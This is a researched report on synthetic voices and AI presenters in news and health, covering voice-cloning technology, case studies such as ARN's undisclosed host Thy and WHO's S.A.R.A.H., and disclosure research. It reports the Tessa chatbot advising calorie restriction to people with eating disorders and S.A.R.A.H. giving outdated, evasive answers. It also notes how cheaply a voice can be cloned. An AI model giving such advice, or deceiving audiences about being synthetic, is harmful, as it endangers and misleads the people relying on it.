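# Disclosing synthetic voices and presenters in newsrooms, health agencies and professional bodies

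## What synthetic presenters are and what disclosure is meant to do

A synthetic presenter is a computer-generated voice, or a generated face and voice together, that addresses an audience on an institution's behalf. Broadcasters and newspapers use them to read bulletins and articles aloud, while health agencies and professional bodies use them to explain services and give advice. A synthetic voice is speech that a computer model generates. If it imitates one identifiable person, it is a voice clone. Disclosure means any notice to the audience that AI generated or altered what they see or hear. A label is a disclosure on the item itself, such as a line of text, an icon or a spoken sentence.

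### From script to speech

Text-to-speech software usually turns writing into audio in three steps, according to *Towards Controllable Speech Synthesis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Xie, Rong and colleagues, 2024). First, a linguistic analyser works out how the text should sound, including the length of each speech sound and which syllables are stressed. An acoustic model then predicts the features of the sound, often as a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time. Finally, a vocoder converts the chart into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Many recent systems skip the first step, which is slow and prone to error, and some use a single model for the whole process.

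Early speech synthesis systems followed handwritten rules or stitched together fragments of recorded speech. Neural networks took over from about 2016, and the newest designs work much like the language models behind chatbots. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes one example, Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its faster version represents each 80 milliseconds of speech as a set of 16 codes. The first code mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail such as the rhythm and melody of speech. The model learned from more than five million hours of recordings in ten languages. Given a script, it predicts the codes one set after another, and a decoder turns them into sound. The first audio comes out after about a tenth of a second, quick enough for conversation.

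To clone a voice, text-to-speech software also needs a sample of the target speaker. Three seconds is enough for Qwen3-TTS. The software can reduce the sample to a list of numbers that characterises the voice, which suits live use, or it can use the sample and its transcript to continue speaking in the same manner, which better preserves the speaker's prosody. It can also create a new voice from a written description. Alibaba's team released the models under a licence that permits free commercial use, so a small newsroom or an impostor can clone a voice for the cost of running a computer.

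The quality of synthetic voices still varies. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-TTS with three other cloning systems on read speech, meetings, emotional speech and air-traffic control. The kind of speech explained four times as much of the variation in results as the choice of system. Qwen3-TTS came first on intelligibility but lagged on prosody, and automated measures ranked the systems differently than human listeners did. An institution choosing a voice would therefore do better to test its own scripts on its own listeners than to rely on published scores.

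### Matching a face to the voice

Two techniques can produce a synthetic presenter's picture. *BabelFake* (2026) describes portrait animation as generating an entire facial performance from a single portrait and a driving signal, usually the audio track. Lip synchronisation starts from existing video and redraws only the region around the mouth to fit new audio. According to *EfficientSync* (2026), portrait-animation models tend to add head movements and shifts of viewpoint, which makes them poorly suited to altering real footage, where pose, lighting and background must stay the same.

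Older portrait systems first predict expression and head position for a three-dimensional model of the face. Newer ones generate video directly from sound using diffusion, a method that starts with random noise and refines it step by step into an image. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists systems that also generate the upper body and hand gestures from one photograph. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The same survey cites MuseTalk, a lip-synchronisation tool that produces 30 frames a second on a graphics processor from 2017, though at a resolution well below broadcast standard.

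### Four kinds of presenter

Institutions can use these tools to make four different things, and audiences can be wrong about each in a different way.

An invented persona is not based on a real person, and the risk is that viewers will think it is. A consented replica copies the face and voice of an employee who has agreed to it. Viewers may know the employee well, but the employee never spoke the words.

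In dubbing, a real speaker did say something, but in another language. A clone of the speaker's voice reads the translation, and lip synchronisation adjusts the mouth to match. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested voice cloning in 16 languages, including Arabic, Malay and Tagalog, and reported strong results in all of them. The tests measured whether the speech was intelligible and resembled the speaker. These measures do not show whether a translation is faithful, and listeners cannot tell from how fluent the clone sounds.

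An interactive agent answers questions from the public. Software usually composes the reply on the spot, so no editor or clinician has read it before the audience hears it. If a notice discloses only that the voice is synthetic, the audience doesn't learn that a machine also chose the words, which is probably more important. These kinds of presenter can overlap, since a replica of a real doctor could also take questions. They also don't match the EU AI Act's category of "deep fake", which covers realistic AI-generated or altered content that would falsely appear authentic.

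### From Ananova to everyday use

The first well-known synthetic presenter was Ananova, an invented persona from the British news agency the Press Association. The green-haired animated newsreader gave her first bulletin on the web on 19 April 2000, according to Guinness World Records' *First virtual newscaster*. Design Week's *Virtual newscaster goes on air* reported that a Scottish games developer had programmed her face to react to serious or light-hearted news. News On 6's *Ananova* (2000) described her movements as a bit jerky and her voice as somewhat robotic. Few viewers can have mistaken her for a human being, so a label would have added little. *Digitized Talking Heads Lend Voices to the Web* described plans for an interactive version that would listen to users and answer their individual questions about the news. The telecoms company Orange bought the business in July 2000 for £95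 million and retired the character in 2004.

That changed on 7 November 2018, when China's state news agency, Xinhua, and the search company Sogou presented a consented replica of the newsreader Qiu Hao at a conference in Wuzhen. Qiu took part in the launch, according to China Daily's *AI virtual anchor debuts* (2018). A user typed in a news text and the replica read it in Qiu's voice, with matching lip movements. A second replica, of the presenter Zhang Zhao, spoke English. China Daily called the product the first "human replica" host. Others shortened this to the first AI news anchor, a title that *Robot news* (McKernan, 2018) disputed by pointing to the earlier Ananova. By February 2019 the two organisations had announced a female anchor, Xin Xiaomeng, and a male one who could stand up and gesture, according to Steger (2019).

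For some years, synthetic presenters were showpieces for organisations with a technology partner. They spread more widely from 2023, as cheap general-purpose tools for generating speech and video became available. China's People's Daily introduced an AI newsreader that year. GMA Network in the Philippines assigned two invented sportscasters, Maia and Marco, to its online coverage of college sport, and local journalists protested that their jobs were at risk. An Australian radio station put a synthetic host on air without telling listeners.

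For more than two decades, companies launching synthetic presenters have said the presenters won't replace people. Ananova's publishing director told Design Week that the presenter was not designed to replace television newsreaders. A Sogou representative told Sixth Tone in 2018 that AI anchors would assist human reporters, and GMA made a similar promise in 2023.

Institutions have several reasons to adopt synthetic presenters. Once a presenter exists, each further bulletin costs little more than the computing time. The Guardian's *China unveils world's first AI news anchor* (2018) reported that the script read by Xinhua's replica at its launch said it could be "endlessly copied" and work all day, every day of the year. One script can go out in many languages, and audio versions serve people who cannot see or read the text. Where reporters face arrest or violence, a generated presenter lets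 them publish without showing a face or using their own voice. These benefits differ greatly in importance, and an argument for using an invented face to protect a reporter in hiding does not also justify using one to save a studio fee.

### Trust, credibility, calibration and discernment

Arguments about disclosure often use "trust" to mean several things at once. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is the behaviour that follows. Credibility is narrower than trust. Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *Believing in Credibility Measures*, treat trust as based on earlier experience, and credibility as a judgement people make in a particular situation while taking in information.

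Credibility can refer to the source or the message. Source credibility concerns the person or body behind a message, and researchers traditionally divide it into expertise and honesty. Message credibility concerns the content. In a common measure developed for news in *Measuring message credibility* (Appelman and Sundar, 2016), people rate how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe an item. The word "authentic" is a problem for synthetic voices, because a listener who learns that a voice is generated may reasonably rate the item as less authentic but just as accurate, which lowers the overall score.

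Suppose a local radio station's rain forecasts are right eight times in ten. Trust is a regular listener's general attitude to the station. Source credibility is whether the forecaster seems competent and honest, and message credibility is whether tonight's warning of snow in June is believable. Source and message credibility can differ, because people sometimes doubt a surprising claim from someone they respect.

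Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. If the station's forecasts are right about eight times in ten, a listener who expects that is well calibrated. One who risks a harvest on the forecast shows what Lee and See call overtrust, and one who ignores it shows distrust. If the station has a synthetic voice read the same forecasts, they are still right eight times in ten, and a well-calibrated listener has no reason to trust them less unless the new process adds errors of its own, such as a misread place name or temperature.

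Discernment requires both true and false items:

*discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items*

Suppose the listener rates weather claims from 1 to 5, and the true ones average 4 and the false ones 2. Discernment is the difference, 2. If a label takes half a point off every claim, the averages drop to 3.5 and 1.5 and discernment is still 2, although the listener believes the true claims less. If the label takes half a point off the true claims only, discernment falls to 1.5. A study that reports only a drop in average belief cannot distinguish these cases.

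People are already fairly good at telling true news from false. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by about 1.1 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false items than at accepting true ones. Excess doubt is therefore a real problem for an institution whose messages are accurate, and a label that merely adds to general suspicion would make it worse.

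### Three aims of disclosure

One purpose of disclosure is to respect the audience's right to know. On this view, people are entitled to know whether a human being is speaking to them, whatever they do with the information. Disclosure fully serves this purpose if they notice and understand it, even if it has no effect on how persuasive the message is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages attributed to an expert AI model were nearly as persuasive as the same messages attributed to a human policy expert or given no label.

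Helping people judge reliability is a different aim. Its success should be measured by calibration and discernment, and it requires different information. A patient listening to a synthetic nurse would learn more from being told which clinician approved the script and when than from being told that software produced the voice.

Disclosure may also be intended to prevent impersonation by helping people tell an institution's real messages from forgeries. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, called for labelling standards partly for this reason, as Eastwood reported in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* Because forgers do not label their work, it helps to mark genuine messages in a way that outsiders cannot easily copy. One such mark is provenance metadata, which is machine-readable, digitally signed data on where a file came from and how it has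 changed. An institution can scrupulously respect its audience's right to know and still make impersonation easier, because people used to hearing its synthetic voice have less reason to suspect a fake one.

People confuse these aims largely because they read a label about origin as a label about accuracy. David Rand, a researcher at MIT, told Eastwood that much AI-generated content is not misleading and that much misleading content is made without AI. A synthetic presenter can, for example, read out a correct dosage. Germani (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argues on these grounds that visible origin labels do not indicate whether content is true and may stigmatise legitimate uses of AI tools.

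Audiences tend to treat an AI label as a sign that content is less likely to be true, even when the label says only how the content was made. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed Americans social media posts with AI-generated images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, a label stating only that AI had generated the content lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.14 standard deviations. This helped participants because every post was misleading, but *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns that labels can also reduce belief in true information. Labeling can also make unlabeled content more believable, including falsehoods made without AI, because people more readily assume that unlabeled content is real as labels become more common. This is known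 as the implied authenticity effect.

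## Deciding whether to use a synthetic presenter in news

Only 12% of people in a survey for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. That share has not changed since 2024, as Coats (2026) reported in *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*, even though AI use has grown rapidly. An editor deciding whether to use a synthetic presenter needs the detail behind that figure and the record of broadcasters that have used one, because what people tell a pollster can differ from what they listen to.

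### What audiences say they accept

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of research notes on the study. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning. Because people volunteer for online panels like this one, the researchers cannot calculate a conventional margin of error. They disregard differences of two percentage points or less.

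The shares below combine respondents who were "very" and "somewhat" comfortable with news produced in each way. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six of the nine countries, gives the fullest breakdown. Again, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% for news made by AI with some human oversight, 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist. In 2026, 19% were comfortable with news made by AI with human oversight, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, and 67% were comfortable with human-made news.

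In 2025, adding a human checker to AI-made news raised comfort by nine points, while putting a human in charge raised it by another 22. A newsroom that promises "a human in the loop" is therefore offering something audiences value only slightly. Many people also doubt the promise, with only 33% thinking that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trusted the news in their country and 19% among those who strongly distrusted it.

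In the 2025 survey, more than half of respondents were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar (55%) or translating articles (53%). Only 26% were comfortable with it creating a realistic image when no photograph exists, and 19% with it creating "an artificial presenter or author", the least popular task. The 2024 result was very similar. But "an artificial presenter or author" could mean a synthetic voice reading a reporter's script or an invented byline over machine-written copy, so an editor can't tell from the 19% figure which of them people mind.

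Comfort with AI in news varies by subject, country and age. In 2024 people accepted AI more readily for arts and lifestyle than for politics and international affairs, and in 2026 discomfort was especially high for commentary and opinion. Respondents in Japan and Argentina are more comfortable than those in Denmark and the UK, and younger people are more comfortable than older ones. Nearly every group still prefers news made by humans.

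One reason for the reluctance seems to be that people think the benefits will go to publishers. In 2025, people were asked to compare news made mostly by AI with news made by a human journalist. Those who expected the AI news to be cheaper to make outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 39 percentage points, and those who expected it to be less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected it to be more trustworthy by 19 points. Distaste for AI itself explains less of the reluctance. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of the researchers, reported that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Among those who used it for news, 72% trusted the answers. People who are happy to ask a chatbot a question may still expect a newsroom to employ someone to read the news.

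Audiences want newsrooms to disclose their use of AI. YouGov polled 2,014 British adults in February 2026, and 80% wanted disclosure when AI had written a piece under journalistic oversight, 79% when it was used for visuals, and 49% even when it was used for proofreading. These answers concern text and pictures, but people probably care at least as much about a synthetic presenter. Labels are still fairly rare, and in the 2026 survey 24% of people recalled seeing one in the past week.

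These surveys asked people what they think of the idea of a synthetic voice without playing them one. A respondent who imagined a robotic newsreader may react differently to a pleasant voice between songs. Three broadcasters have run something closer to a real test. One told its listeners nothing, one announced its artificial hosts in advance, and one waited until the end of the programme to reveal that its presenter was artificial.

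### CADA and "Workdays with Thy"

From about November 2024, a synthetic presenter called Thy hosted a hip-hop programme every weekday from 11am to 3pm on CADA, a Sydney youth station owned by the Australian Radio Network (ARN), one of the country's largest commercial radio groups. The programme's page invited anyone having a "bleh" day to let Thy lift their mood. Nothing on the station's website or in its promotional material indicated that Thy was synthetic, according to ARY News' *Australian Radio Network Faces Backlash Over AI-generated host* (2025).

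A tipster told Stephanie Coombes, a Sydney journalist with a background in radio, that a host called Thy did not exist. In *Meet Thy*, a post in her newsletter The Carpet, she reported that only the websites of CADA and ARN mentioned Thy, and asked why the host had no surname or biography. The Independent reported that an analysis of clips then found that the words "old school" sounded identical in different shows. The Australian Financial Review got confirmation of the story in April 2025, after Thy had been on air for about six months. Fayed Tohme, who led the project at ARN, wrote in a LinkedIn post he later deleted that Thy "sounds real" and had fans.

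Thy turned out to be hard to classify as either an invented persona or a replica made with consent. ARN told the trade publication Mediaweek that an employee had lent the project her real name, photograph and voice, which ARN had cloned, and that she was "very much involved". According to Lee (2025), in *'Tokenistic and backwards'*, she was believed to work in the finance department. She was a real person, but she had never presented the programme that listeners thought she was presenting.

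Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, told Mediaweek that listeners had been deceived and that ARN owed them an apology and a label on all AI-generated programming. She doubted that a finance employee could have given informed consent to the cloning of her voice, and asked what would happen if the woman disagreed with what the clone said. "She's basically a puppet," Lim said. She also called the choice of an Asian woman tokenistic. Coombes had looked through the hosts on nine ARN stations and found that only Thy appeared not to be white. ARN did not tell Mediaweek whether it had paid the employee, and it did not name the people who wrote her lines.

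ARN defended the trial by saying that broadcasters around the world were exploring the technology and that it had learned a good deal, including how much real personalities matter. ElevenLabs, which supplied the voice software, published its own account that week, stressing that the employee had consented and writing of ARN, "They're not replacing people." But RadioInfo, an Australian trade site, reported that after recent redundancies, ARN's staff worried the company would use such hosts more widely to cut costs.

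The programme continued after it was exposed, and Thy was still on air in November 2025. That month, WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) put the station's cumulative audience, the number of people who tune in at some point during the survey period, at 151,000. The trade body noted gains among listeners aged 25 to 39, and in listening to "the AI voice clone Thy" in the mornings and afternoons. These figures show that listeners did not leave in large numbers, but not that the scandal helped, since ElevenLabs had already claimed about 160,000 listeners for the station in April.

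That result fits badly with Coombes's verdict, in The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, that ARN had "gutted their credibility". But they could both be true, because people can keep listening to a music station they no longer quite believe without risking anything. The same listeners might react very differently to a concealed synthetic voice reading a bushfire warning.

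### OFF Radio Kraków

The Polish station OFF Radio Kraków was open about using artificial hosts, as Lim wanted ARN to be, and its experiment lasted a week. The station, an offshoot of the public broadcaster Radio Kraków, relaunched in October 2024 with three such hosts aimed at young listeners. Emilia Nowak, 20, covered popular culture, Jakub Zieliński, 22, covered technology and music, and Alex Szulc, 23, covered identity and queer culture. Their ages and biographies were invented. In one early programme Emilia "interviewed" the Nobel prize-winning poet Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012. The head of the poet's foundation had agreed to it.

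A few weeks earlier, the station had parted with about a dozen journalists. One of them, the film critic Mateusz Demski, published an open letter against replacing employees with AI, and more than 15,000 people signed the accompanying petition within days. Demski called the relaunch a dangerous precedent for everyone in the media and creative industries. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he was a fan of AI but thought it was crossing certain boundaries.

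Marcin Pulit, the head of Radio Kraków, denied that anyone had lost their job because of AI. He said the station had ended the contracts because its audience was close to zero, and that he wanted the experiment to start a debate about AI in the media. He had planned to run it for three months but stopped it at the end of October, saying that a week had produced so many opinions and observations that there was no point in continuing.

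OFF Radio Kraków was open about its hosts, so better labelling could not have saved them. The protest was about the dismissed journalists. Disclosure may even have brought it on sooner, because the journalists learned exactly what would replace them and when. ARN avoided that argument for six months by keeping quiet about its presenter at CADA, and other managers will have noticed. But the two stations differ in too many other ways to show that concealment works. OFF Radio Kraków was publicly funded, had just lost its staff, and attributed invented words to a national literary figure, while CADA mostly played records.

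### Channel 4's Dispatches

On 20 October 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed *Will AI Take My Job?*, an edition of its current affairs series Dispatches that set AI tools against professionals in medicine, law, photography and music. The presenter, who appeared to report from several locations, was AI-generated. At the end she told viewers that she did not exist, had not been to any of the places, and was the first AI presenter on British television. The production company, Kalel Productions, had commissioned her from an AI fashion business, Seraphinne Vallora.

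The programme deliberately concealed that its presenter was synthetic. A label in the opening titles would have kept viewers from learning how easily a synthetic face can fool them. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, called the device a stunt and said the broadcaster would not make a habit of it. She argued that it showed how easily audiences can be taken in by material they cannot check. Nick Parnes, the head of Kalel, said that using an AI presenter was getting cheaper by the week.

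Journalists have long accepted some temporary deception, such as undercover filming, when it serves the public and the programme itself reveals it. The Dispatches film fits reasonably well in that tradition, because its purpose required deception and the broadcaster disclosed it voluntarily. No protest on the Polish scale followed. However, a disclosure in the last minute misses viewers who switched off earlier and anyone who later sees only a clip. The approach also works only about once, because a second film with the same twist would be hard to distinguish from ordinary concealment that is later admitted.

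Complaints to the regulator are not enough to establish how viewers felt. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply the British regulator gave to a member of the public, reports 234 complaints that mentioned AI between 16 November 2023 and 27 May 2026, or fewer than eight a month across all platforms. The request's search terms ranged from "deepfake" to "chatbot", and Ofcom withheld the breakdown by platform on legal grounds, so the total could include many complaints about presenters or none. Even a low count would be weak evidence that audiences were content, because people cannot complain about a synthetic voice they have not noticed, and most listeners did not notice Thy's during its first months on air.

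### Uses that drew less protest

Some synthetic presenters have caused much less trouble. In August 2024, after Venezuela's disputed presidential election and a wave of arrests, the Latin American journalism organisation Connectas launched video bulletins with two AI presenters, El Pana and La Chama. Journalists from a group of independent outlets supplied the reporting. The presenters told viewers from the start that they were not real and were being used because anyone who showed their own face might go to prison. They did not replace anyone who could have done the job safely, and human journalists still did the reporting, an arrangement that survey respondents accept more readily.

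The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of Audio. Episode 2* describes a narrower experiment at the Swiss public station Couleur 3. For one day, 27 April 2023, the station broadcast cloned voices of its own hosts, AI-written scripts and AI-composed music. This went further than CADA in that software also chose the words. But the experiment had a fixed end, and the cloned voices belonged to the station's real presenters, who had jobs to return to.

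Less noticeable uses have become routine. In the institute's 2025 survey, 14% of people said they regularly came across a feature that turns news articles into audio, and 11% one that turns them into video. When a synthetic voice reads an article aloud, the article still has a human author named at the top, and the publisher does not invent a personal life for the voice.

A text-based example from 2026 shows how a newsroom can name an artificial contributor without inventing a person. The Media Copilot, a site about AI and journalism, credits some of its articles to "The Copilot", whose biography describes it as a generative AI writer. One of these articles, about the Reuters Institute's survey, names a human editor, Romy Abu-Fadel, and ends with a note that the site's editors revise the AI drafts. The survey suggests that most readers won't like this arrangement, but they know whom to write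 to about a mistake.

### Objections that a label does not answer

If ARN had introduced Thy as an AI host on the first day, it would have avoided Lim's complaint about deception, but not most of the other complaints. Editors who treat disclosure as the only ethical question are likely to face the others after launch, as Radio Kraków did.

The most obvious concern is lost work. The usual promise to replace no one is convincing only if the slot would otherwise have stayed empty. Thy was on air for four hours every weekday, a job that some junior presenter could have had, whether or not ARN dismissed anyone to create Thy. In Kraków, listeners saw synthetic presenters arrive after journalists had left, and that order of events counted for more than Pulit's explanation that the audience was close to zero, even if the explanation was true.

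Invented identities raise a different problem, because a persona needs an age, a sex, an accent and often an ethnicity, and each implies experience that nobody had. OFF Radio Kraków's Alex was to speak about queer culture without having lived in it, and CADA's Thy appeared to add an Asian woman to a line-up that had very few. Labelling the presenter as synthetic makes this plainer, and possibly worse, because the audience learns that the station preferred a simulated member of the group to a real one. But a station that gave all its synthetic hosts majority accents and faces would also attract criticism. Using a voice with no name or backstory avoids most of this problem.

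Using a synthetic presenter also changes who is accountable. Listeners can write to a human presenter, challenge her in public and watch her correct herself, and she can refuse to read something. A synthetic presenter will read anything, so responsibility moves entirely to people the audience can't see. At CADA, even the division of work between people and software is unclear. Coombes wrote that a person had to type every sentence before the software could speak it, but ElevenLabs described a "fully-automated listening experience".

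The person whose voice is cloned also has interests at stake. ElevenLabs said that ARN's synthetic voice was live within an hour of the samples being uploaded, but the person should have longer than that to decide what she is agreeing to. An employee may find it hard to refuse her employer, and agreeing to a trial does not obviously mean agreeing to several years of daily broadcasts or to scripts she has never seen.

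### What broadcasters stand to gain

In some settings, there are good reasons to use a synthetic presenter. The clearest is to protect reporters. The Venezuelan bulletins, for example, could hardly have used a visible human host. Audio versions and dubbing widen access. Making a synthetic presenter also helps newsrooms understand the tools and explain them to audiences who will encounter them elsewhere.

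Critics are quick to assume that broadcasters use synthetic presenters to save money, the reason broadcasters are least willing to give. The savings are smaller than they look when people still write the scripts. Coombes estimated that a casual presenter for Thy's shift would cost about A$35,000 a year, and she suspected that ARN's contract with ElevenLabs cost roughly as much, though she had no figure for it. She said someone also had to write each line, convert it to an audio file and load it into the station's playback system, whereas a human presenter can just speak into a microphone.

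Automating the script would remove most of that labour, but also the person who notices that a place name is wrong or that a joke is in poor taste on the day of a disaster. This trade-off is uncomfortable for editors because only 12% of people are comfortable with the cheapest version of a synthetic presenter. A synthetic presenter looks more economical when a newsroom broadcasts one carefully checked script many times, for instance in a dozen languages or as hourly traffic reports, than when the presenter has to fill four hours with chat.

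Familiarity has not reduced the resistance so far, as the unchanged 12% shows. However, 43% of people in 2025 expected large differences in how responsibly news outlets would use AI, against 28% who expected small ones, so an outlet with a good reason and a careful process has some chance of getting credit for them. Measuring how much a label currently reduces credibility requires experiments rather than opinion polls.

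### Questions to settle before going ahead

An editor who can answer the following questions in writing, and would not mind seeing the answers published, has dealt with most of the problems that arose in Sydney and Kraków.

1. What will the synthetic presenter do that a member of staff could not? "It protects a source" and "it reaches Tagalog speakers" are answers that an audience can weigh. If the honest answer is money, the editor should check the sum with the cost of writing and checking included.
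2. Who writes the words, who approves them, and who will answer by name for a mistake? For a presenter that responds to the public live, someone also needs the authority and the means to take it off air at once.
3. Whose voice and face are they? A person who lends either should know the pay, the programmes, how long the arrangement lasts and how to end it. She should be able to veto a script, and the contract should cover what happens to the clone when she leaves.
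4. Does the presenter need a name, an age or an ethnicity? If so, how many real people of that background does the station put on air?
5. Whose work will it take over, now or later? Those people should hear it from the editor before they hear it from the presenter.
6. When will the audience find out, and from whom? A plan that depends on nobody asking will probably fail, as ARN's did when a newsletter writer wondered about a surname. Where a programme needs a period of concealment to make its point, the editor should be able to explain why a disclosed version would not work, and how people who miss the ending will learn the truth.
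7. Which subjects are out of bounds? The surveys suggest keeping synthetic presenters away from commentary and politics first. Emergencies need a separate decision, because speed and many languages favour a synthetic voice there, while a listener who doubts it may come to harm.
8. What result would end the trial? Radio Kraków intended three months and stopped after one week, and ARN described as a trial something that was still running a year after it began. Setting the length and the measures beforehand, and including a measure of trust as well as audience size, makes it harder for a trial to become permanent without anyone having decided that it should.

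## Deciding whether to use one for health and professional advice

Misjudging a synthetic presenter may lose a newsroom its audience's goodwill, but in a hospital it may injure somebody, because people act on health advice, often alone and soon after hearing it. Spisak recalls in *The WHO's unhealthy approach to artificial intelligence* that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew Tessa, a chatbot intended to replace its helpline, after it recommended that people with eating disorders restrict their calories and weigh themselves often.

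Advice also depends more than news does on who is speaking. Few patients can check a dose themselves, and few tenants can check a legal deadline, so they rely on a speaker who is trained and has a licence they could lose. A newsreader doesn't need such qualifications because reporters and editors are responsible for the script. A synthetic presenter has no licence, so an institution that uses one to give advice has to show in some other way that a qualified person is responsible for what it says.

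### S.A.R.A.H.

The World Health Organization (WHO) released a synthetic adviser, S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), to the public on 2 April 2024 (WHO, 2024). Users could talk or type to an animated woman in eight languages, at any hour, about subjects such as giving up smoking, eating well and coping with stress. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the answers. If users turned on their cameras, the software also analysed their facial expressions so that it could respond sympathetically. Soul Machines, a New Zealand company, built the avatar. It had also built the avatar for Florence, a WHO virtual health worker from 2021 that gave basic information about Covid-19 and tobacco.

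WHO was open about S.A.R.A.H. being artificial. It called S.A.R.A.H. a "digital health promoter" rather than a nurse or doctor, and described the project as a prototype. When asked its gender, S.A.R.A.H. answered that it was a chatbot and had none, according to The Star's *AI-powered World Health chatbot is flubbing some answers* (2024).

The same article, a Bloomberg report from the month of the launch, listed several failures. S.A.R.A.H. said the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in clinical trials, although American regulators had approved it in January 2023. Asked whether hepatitis deaths were increasing, it gave no details from a recent WHO report until the user told it to check WHO's website. A radiologist asked where to get a mammogram in Washington, DC, and got no answer. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. A current model that can search the web would probably handle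 all three questions, so these errors are a poor guide to what a health agency could build today.

WHO's precautions caused a different problem by making S.A.R.A.H.'s answers vague. WHO had programmed the chatbot to avoid subjects outside its remit, and it often referred people to a WHO web page or their own doctor. When Germani and colleagues gave it ten false health statements written by GPT-3.5-turbo, some of its replies changed the subject or lacked the evidence needed to refute the claim, according to *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*. Vague answers are less likely to harm anyone, but they also give people little reason to use the chatbot.

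In the disclaimer, which Spisak found at the bottom of the web page, WHO disclosed the use of AI and warned that answers might be inaccurate. It also took "no responsibility for any conversation content", said this content "in no way represents" its views, and told people to check the WHO website for the most accurate information. WHO had therefore put its name on S.A.R.A.H. but disowned its answers, even though many people presumably used it because of that name.

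*AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* (van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) compares S.A.R.A.H. with WHO's own six ethical principles for AI in health, published in 2021. It warns that S.A.R.A.H.'s authoritative tone and polished appearance could lead people to overestimate its expertise. If a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, S.A.R.A.H. advised seeking clinical help but offered no concrete resources. Users faced three separate privacy policies and had no clear way to report a harmful answer. The team also showed S.A.R.A.H. to 25 people aged 16 to 23 in Rotterdam, who found its answers long and too general and disliked the feeling that it was watching them.

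WHO has taken S.A.R.A.H. out of public use since van Kolfschooten and colleagues tested it in early 2025. WHO's *S.A.R.A.H.* page describes it as a "pioneering research prototype" and a proof of concept. The page gives no date or reason for the withdrawal, and no measurements of whether users learned anything or changed their habits. Soul Machines went into receivership on 5 February 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Soul Machines in receivership*). The two events may be unrelated, but an agency that depends on one company for its presenter should plan for that company's failure.

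### How hospitals and medical teachers have disclosed theirs

A patient video from Bradford Hospitals, part of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), carries a more useful notice because it tells viewers what is synthetic and who checked the content. The notice, in English and Urdu, states that an AI-generated avatar is delivering medical text "fully verified by our NHS clinical and translation teams". WHO could not have given the same assurance about S.A.R.A.H., because software composed its replies in real time.

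Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Florida wanted patients to be able to ask questions without risking unchecked answers. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes a replica of a plastic surgeon made from photographs and 15 seconds of his voice. When a patient asked a question, a language model matched it to one of ten topics, and the system played a video answer that the surgical team had approved in advance. It handled 297 of 300 questions correctly. In two of the three failures it played the wrong answer, which could be worse than playing none.

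Haider and colleagues told all 30 patients that they were dealing with an AI replica of a surgeon, and all 30 found it trustworthy. The study can't show that transparency increased trust, as Haider and colleagues conclude, because no patient saw the replica without being told it was AI. The patients also already knew the surgeon, and each received $100 for taking part.

Croatia's health ministry and public health institute launched an assistant called ZdrAVKO in January 2026, according to HINA's *Croatia launches AI health assistant "ZdrAVKO" to improve public health literacy* (2026). People use it through WhatsApp to ask about prevention and screening, and the two bodies introduced it as an AI assistant. An agency can answer questions around the clock in a messaging app without creating a fictional health worker.

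Medical schools can also use synthetic voices for training. In *Voice Cloning Using AI vs Traditional Audio Recording for Prerecorded Courses*, Gavoille, Subtil and Nourredine (2026) gave medical students in Lyon four short lectures with identical slides and scripts, in either the teacher's recorded voice or a clone of it. Among the 64 students who watched, test scores averaged 51.2 out of 100 with the clone and 51.8 with the recording, a difference well within chance. Cloning reduced the teacher's work on each ten-minute video from 35 minutes to 22.5.

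The Lyon students did not learn that the study concerned a cloned voice until a debriefing at the end. One of them had already recognised the voice as AI-generated and was very unhappy about it. An ethics committee had approved the study, and there was a reason for the concealment, because students who knew might have listened differently. A medical school that used cloned voices in its ordinary courses would not have that reason to conceal them.

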